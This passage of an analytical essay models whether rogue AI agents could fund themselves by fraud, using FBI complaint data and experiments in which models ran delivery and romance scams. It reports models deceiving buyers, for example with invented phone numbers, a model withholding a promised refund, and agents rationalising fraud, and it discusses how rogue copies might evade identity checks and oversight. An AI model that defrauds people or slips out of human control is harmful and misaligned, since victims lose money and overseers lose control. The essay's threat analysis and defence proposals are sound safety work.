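| Chance that honest income is enough (*h*) | Total if *f* = 0.3 | Total if *f* = 0.6 | Increase |
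|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The increase equals the rise in *f* multiplied by (1 − *h*). The study should therefore change the mind of someone who thinks honest income is unlikely, but have little effect on someone who thinks it is nearly certain. The numbers are only illustrations.

### Routes that succeed or fail together

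Independence is unrealistic, because an agent that forgets what it promised last week will struggle with both clients and victims. Without that assumption, the formula becomes

*chance of self-funding = h + (1 − h) × g*

where *g* is the chance that fraud would be enough for an agent that can't earn an honest living. Suppose *h* and *f* are both 0.5. If they are independent, the total is 0.75. If the only agents capable of living on fraud are those that could have earned the money honestly, *g* is zero and the total falls to 0.5. If fraud works for exactly the agents that can't earn honestly, the total is 1.

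The freelance tests described earlier give some reason to think *g* is above zero. Many agents failed them because they delivered incomplete or corrupted files, which wouldn't stop a scammer who never delivers anything.

Both routes may also share an obstacle, such as the need for a human proxy. Let *b* be the chance that the agent gets past it, and let *h* and *f* be the chances of success once it has:

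*chance of self-funding = b × [1 − (1 − h)(1 − f)]*

If *b* is 0.2, the total cannot exceed 0.2, however good the agent is at scams. With *h* at 0.1, doubling *f* from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the total from 0.07 to 0.13. Keeping *f* at 0.3 and doubling *b* to 0.4 raises it to 0.15. Research on whether people would act as proxies could therefore be more useful than another study of how well AI systems lie.

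The server operator is a better example than a proxy of an obstacle that honest and fraudulent agents share, because every agent that rents computing power depends on someone to keep the machine on. An agent can do without a proxy by taking cryptocurrency through its own website. A fraudster can also use a false identity, which an honest agent can't.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is based on complaints from the public about internet crime. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That was 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

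| Type of fraud | AI-linked losses | All reported losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints, including other types | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

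In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a company's executive or supplier and asks an employee to send money. AI can write the email or imitate the executive's voice. Investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations and to make fake videos of celebrities recommending fraudulent investments.

These figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI points to the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because many scammers don't use AI. Some victims may also blame AI for messages a person typed.

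Many fraud victims never complain. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, after allowing for unreported cases. The FBI's total for that year was $16.6 billion, about a twelfth as much, though the two agencies don't count exactly the same crimes.

Even a perfect count of AI-linked losses would mostly measure what people steal using AI. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The FBI has no category for an AI that steals for itself.

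### A delivery scam run by models

Experiments can remove the human scammer from the conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models on a common marketplace scam in which a seller offers something for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, instructed each model to offer free patio furniture and get the buyer to pay $70 for delivery, or $35 in advance and $35 on arrival. A second copy of the same model played the buyer, who ranged from credulous to guarded.

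The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), typically by the third turn. Running both sides of all the conversations cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

An agent earning $35 to $70 per victim would need roughly 130 to 890 victims a year, or between one every three days and two and a half a day, to cover the $9,000 to $31,000 cost of running the inexpensive model constantly. The cost of 2.5 cents per victim covers only the conversation. Squire did not test whether a model could open marketplace accounts, post listings or set up payment accounts, and the instructions supplied usernames for four payment apps. The simulated buyers also already wanted the furniture and accepted that delivery would cost something, whereas a real scammer has to find such people.

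The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found. This buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model agreed to act as the seller, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three buyers. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and got paid every time. The instructions ruled out calls, so the buyer couldn't check the number by ringing it, as a real buyer could have.

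The results depended heavily on the model. Grok refused every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to accept payment on delivery, which protected the buyer. Kimi and the tested versions of Qwen, GLM, Nemotron and DeepSeek showed no such caution. All five are open-weight, so a rogue AI could keep using them even if their developers objected, and refusals by the best-behaved commercial models therefore offer little reassurance.

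### Scams that last for weeks

Romance scammers court or befriend a victim for weeks before recommending a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed were human. One was an agent built mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the other was a person from a university who had received six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%.

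That is about ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so the choice of app may explain some of the difference. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger. And because the researchers asked the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, the AI didn't have to find them or keep them interested. Still, it kept up a false identity for a week, and when it forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology.

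Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in real scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff looked for victims and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% included the managers, the people who got victims to invest and those who laundered the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages, which workers copied and pasted by hand. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

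The insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than AI models. Squire's figure of 2.5 cents seems to conflict with this, but it was for a short exchange about furniture, which takes far less computation than weeks of daily conversation. Model prices may also have changed since the interviews.

| Evidence | What the AI did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | Helped produce messages, profiles, voices and videos | The schemes themselves; criminals collected the money |
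| Squire's delivery scam | Held the whole conversation | The plan and the payment usernames; no real money moved |
| Gressel and colleagues' experiment | Kept up a friendship for a week, then made a request | The volunteers, the false identity and a daily plan; no money moved |
| Real romance scams, from the interviews | Translated, polished and drafted messages | Accounts, fake trading sites, the final persuasion and the laundering |

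An AI might be able to buy some of what people supplied. Scammers told the researchers that the identity documents for a social media profile often cost $70 to $100, and one said a copy of a fake trading website cost a little over $200. Cashing out may also have become easier. About 74% of the AI-linked losses in the FBI's figures involved cryptocurrency, which an agent can receive in its own wallet and spend directly on some services. Humans look harder to replace in the final persuasion, since syndicates gave that job only to their most skilled people.

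### From a victim's loss to an agent's income

Suppose an AI did run a scam by itself. Its income would still be smaller than its victims' losses:

*income from fraud = losses − money recovered − payments to helpers − cost of failed attempts*

If victims lose $100,000 and banks recover $20,000, $80,000 remains. The people who supply accounts and launder the money take 30% of that, leaving $56,000. Identities, advertising and conversations that produce no payment cost another $20,000, leaving $36,000. These numbers are invented, but each deduction is realistic. Romance scammers also return some of the money by letting victims make small withdrawals, to convince them that the investment is real.

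Many fraud experiments end well before any victim would pay. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that 53.8% of recipients clicked a link in AI-written emails tailored to them, compared with 54.2% for emails by human experts and 11.5% for a control group. To estimate profits, the researchers had to assume how often a click would lead to revenue. They calculated that, whatever that rate was, AI would be more profitable than human experts for groups of about 5,000 targets, though it could still lose money.

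Honest income creates the opposite problem, because it generates no complaints. If 95 of every 100 self-funding agents made their money honestly, a database of complaints to the FBI would contain only the other five, and someone who relied on it would conclude that AI systems support themselves by fraud. The same bias probably affects public discussion, since the news covers voice-cloning scams that empty pensioners' accounts but not agents that sell code checks.

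### What fraud could add to an honest income

Success at fraud is some evidence that an AI has the skills honest work requires. Suppose that half of agents are generally capable. These have a 60% chance of earning an honest living and an 80% chance of passing a scam test, while the rest have a 5% chance of earning an honest living and a 20% chance of passing. A randomly chosen agent then has a 32.5% chance of earning an honest living. If it passes the test, that chance rises to 49%, because it is probably one of the capable agents.

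The real effect is probably smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment already gives direct evidence of honest persuasion, so a scam test adds little on that point. Gressel and colleagues' week-long conversations add more, because a freelancer also has to remember a client's wishes for days. But neither experiment shows whether an agent can finish a floor plan, and unfinished or faulty work would be the most common reason it didn't get paid.

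Fraud could also bring in larger sums. The average loss in the AI-linked complaints was about $40,000, enough to run one agent constantly on the inexpensive model for 1.25 to 4.5 years. A few very large losses may account for much of that average, and the agent wouldn't keep all of the money. Even so, one large successful fraud could give it a reserve that an honest freelancer would need hundreds of small jobs to build.

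Fraud income matters more for growth than for survival. A modest income can support one copy, but a thousand copies need $9 million to $31 million a year. If all the AI-linked losses had gone to rogue AIs, the money would have paid for about 29,000 to 102,000 copies for a year. Evidence of lucrative fraud could therefore change an estimate of how many rogue AIs there might be, even if honest income made the survival of one almost certain.

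A second source of income also helps when the first fails. Suppose the chances in the model apply to a single year, and the agent has to cover its costs in each of ten independent years. With *h* at 0.9 and no fraud, it has a 35% chance of lasting all ten years. Adding fraud raises this to 48% if *f* is 0.3 and to 66% if *f* is 0.6. The small difference between 0.93 and 0.96 in the table therefore becomes substantial over ten years.

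Fraud could put an agent's honest income at risk. A complaint could lead a platform to close the agent's account or a stablecoin issuer to freeze its wallet, which would cut off both honest and fraudulent income. Fraud is therefore most useful to an agent that has already lost its honest income and has little left to protect.

### Would an honest agent drift into fraud?

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent might turn to crime even if nobody designed it to. As it adjusts its methods to keep revenue coming in, it may find that illegal or borderline activities pay much better than the alternatives. It could then refine those activities according to what works, whereas ordinary malicious software usually stays as its author wrote it. Marino and Juels imagine an operator telling an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it chooses, and the agent launching a pyramid scheme in response.

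Nobody has tested these claims over a long period. Qu and colleagues cite research on the use of language models for spam, phishing and manipulation, but that research shows only that models can do these things, not that an AI running an honest business would start doing them. The closest evidence is probably the simulated vending machine business, where Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise its bank balance and withheld a refund it had promised.

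In 472 conversations in Squire's experiment, the models' reasoning or messages showed that they recognised the scam. They refused or warned the buyer in 194 of these, agreed to payment on delivery in 136, and took the money in 133. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", though it had no means of delivering anything. An agent may therefore commit fraud without deciding to cheat, by convincing itself that a profitable arrangement is acceptable.

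But the instructions had already specified the method, including the advance payment. An agent looking for its own source of income might never have come up with that method. Some models also treated the task as mere role-play in their reasoning, and might have behaved differently with a real buyer.

A population of agents could drift towards fraud even if no individual agent changed its behaviour. Suppose a group has 99 honest copies and one fraudulent copy. If honest copies earn enough to double in number each year and fraudulent copies earn enough to quadruple, the fraudulent copies outnumber the honest ones after seven years. But if complaints lead hosts to shut down half of the fraudulent copies every year, both groups grow at the same rate and fraud stays at 1%. The drift therefore depends on how quickly people catch fraudulent copies as well as on how much fraud earns.

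Qu and colleagues expect safety training to reduce drift but not eliminate it. The differences between models in Squire's experiment support the claim that it reduces drift. An agent built on Opus would probably pass up a lot of dishonest income that one built on Kimi would take. But a rogue AI that can retrain or replace its own model might not keep those scruples, especially if they cost it money.

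### Warning signs and defences

Reports of AI fraud could fall because rogue AIs had found honest work or become better at hiding their scams, so a fall would not show that they had run out of money. A rise would be just as ambiguous, since human criminals using better tools would produce the same complaints.

In this model, preventing fraud does less to stop an AI from funding itself when *h* is high. If *h* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.6, making fraud impossible cuts the chance of self-funding from 0.64 to 0.10. If *h* is 0.9 and *f* is still 0.6, the chance falls only from 0.96 to 0.90. Stopping fraud is worthwhile in both cases because it protects people.

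Many defences against fraud begin with a complaint or a suspicious message. For example, an FBI team that tries to stop fraudulent transfers relies on victims to report them quickly. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024. If an AI earned its money honestly, there would be no victims to report it or for such a campaign to protect.

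Automatic filters have a similar limitation. Gressel and colleagues tested three on simulated conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams, which typically contain threats and urgent demands, but none of the filters correctly identified any romance scams. Filters that miss fraud in friendly conversation won't flag a truthful discussion of a client's logo. Training models to refuse scams doesn't prevent honest work either, because a model that refuses to collect a fake delivery fee will still build a website.

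Identity checks are an exception. Banks and freelance platforms use them partly to prevent fraud, but the checks also keep out an honest agent that has no identity to show. They may affect the honest agent more, since a dishonest one can buy someone else's documents.

Other controls can target features that honest and dishonest agents share. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power, adding costs for fully automated participants in online markets, and requiring proof of a human in sensitive settings. Marino and Juels propose adapting financial fraud detection systems to recognise agents' activity on blockchains. They also see the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money as useful places to impose controls, though an agent could choose an exchange with lax checks or avoid exchanges by paying for what it needs with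 stablecoins.

Governments could also try to cut off honest income directly. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about AI systems that copy themselves without human control, many countries make it a crime to pay a rogue AI or help it in any way. Some of the AIs evade the checks by stealing identities or paying people to help. The scenario is speculation, but such a law would be hard to enforce, because a client who doesn't know that a seller is a rogue AI can't obey it and has no reason to report good work.

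In the same scenario, governments target the most harmful AIs first. This is sensible, but it would favour agents that earn money without drawing attention. If such an agent later lost its income or changed its aims, it might already have savings, working copies of itself and a good reputation.

Hosting companies may be better placed to notice an AI that earns money honestly, because they would see what it buys from them. A customer who runs a large model day and night, pays from a wallet that receives many small sums, and rents a new server whenever an old one is about to close would deserve a closer look. Plenty of legitimate automated businesses would also fit that description, so a host would still have to find out whether a person was in charge. Hosts would also have no purchases to examine if an AI took computing power without paying for it.
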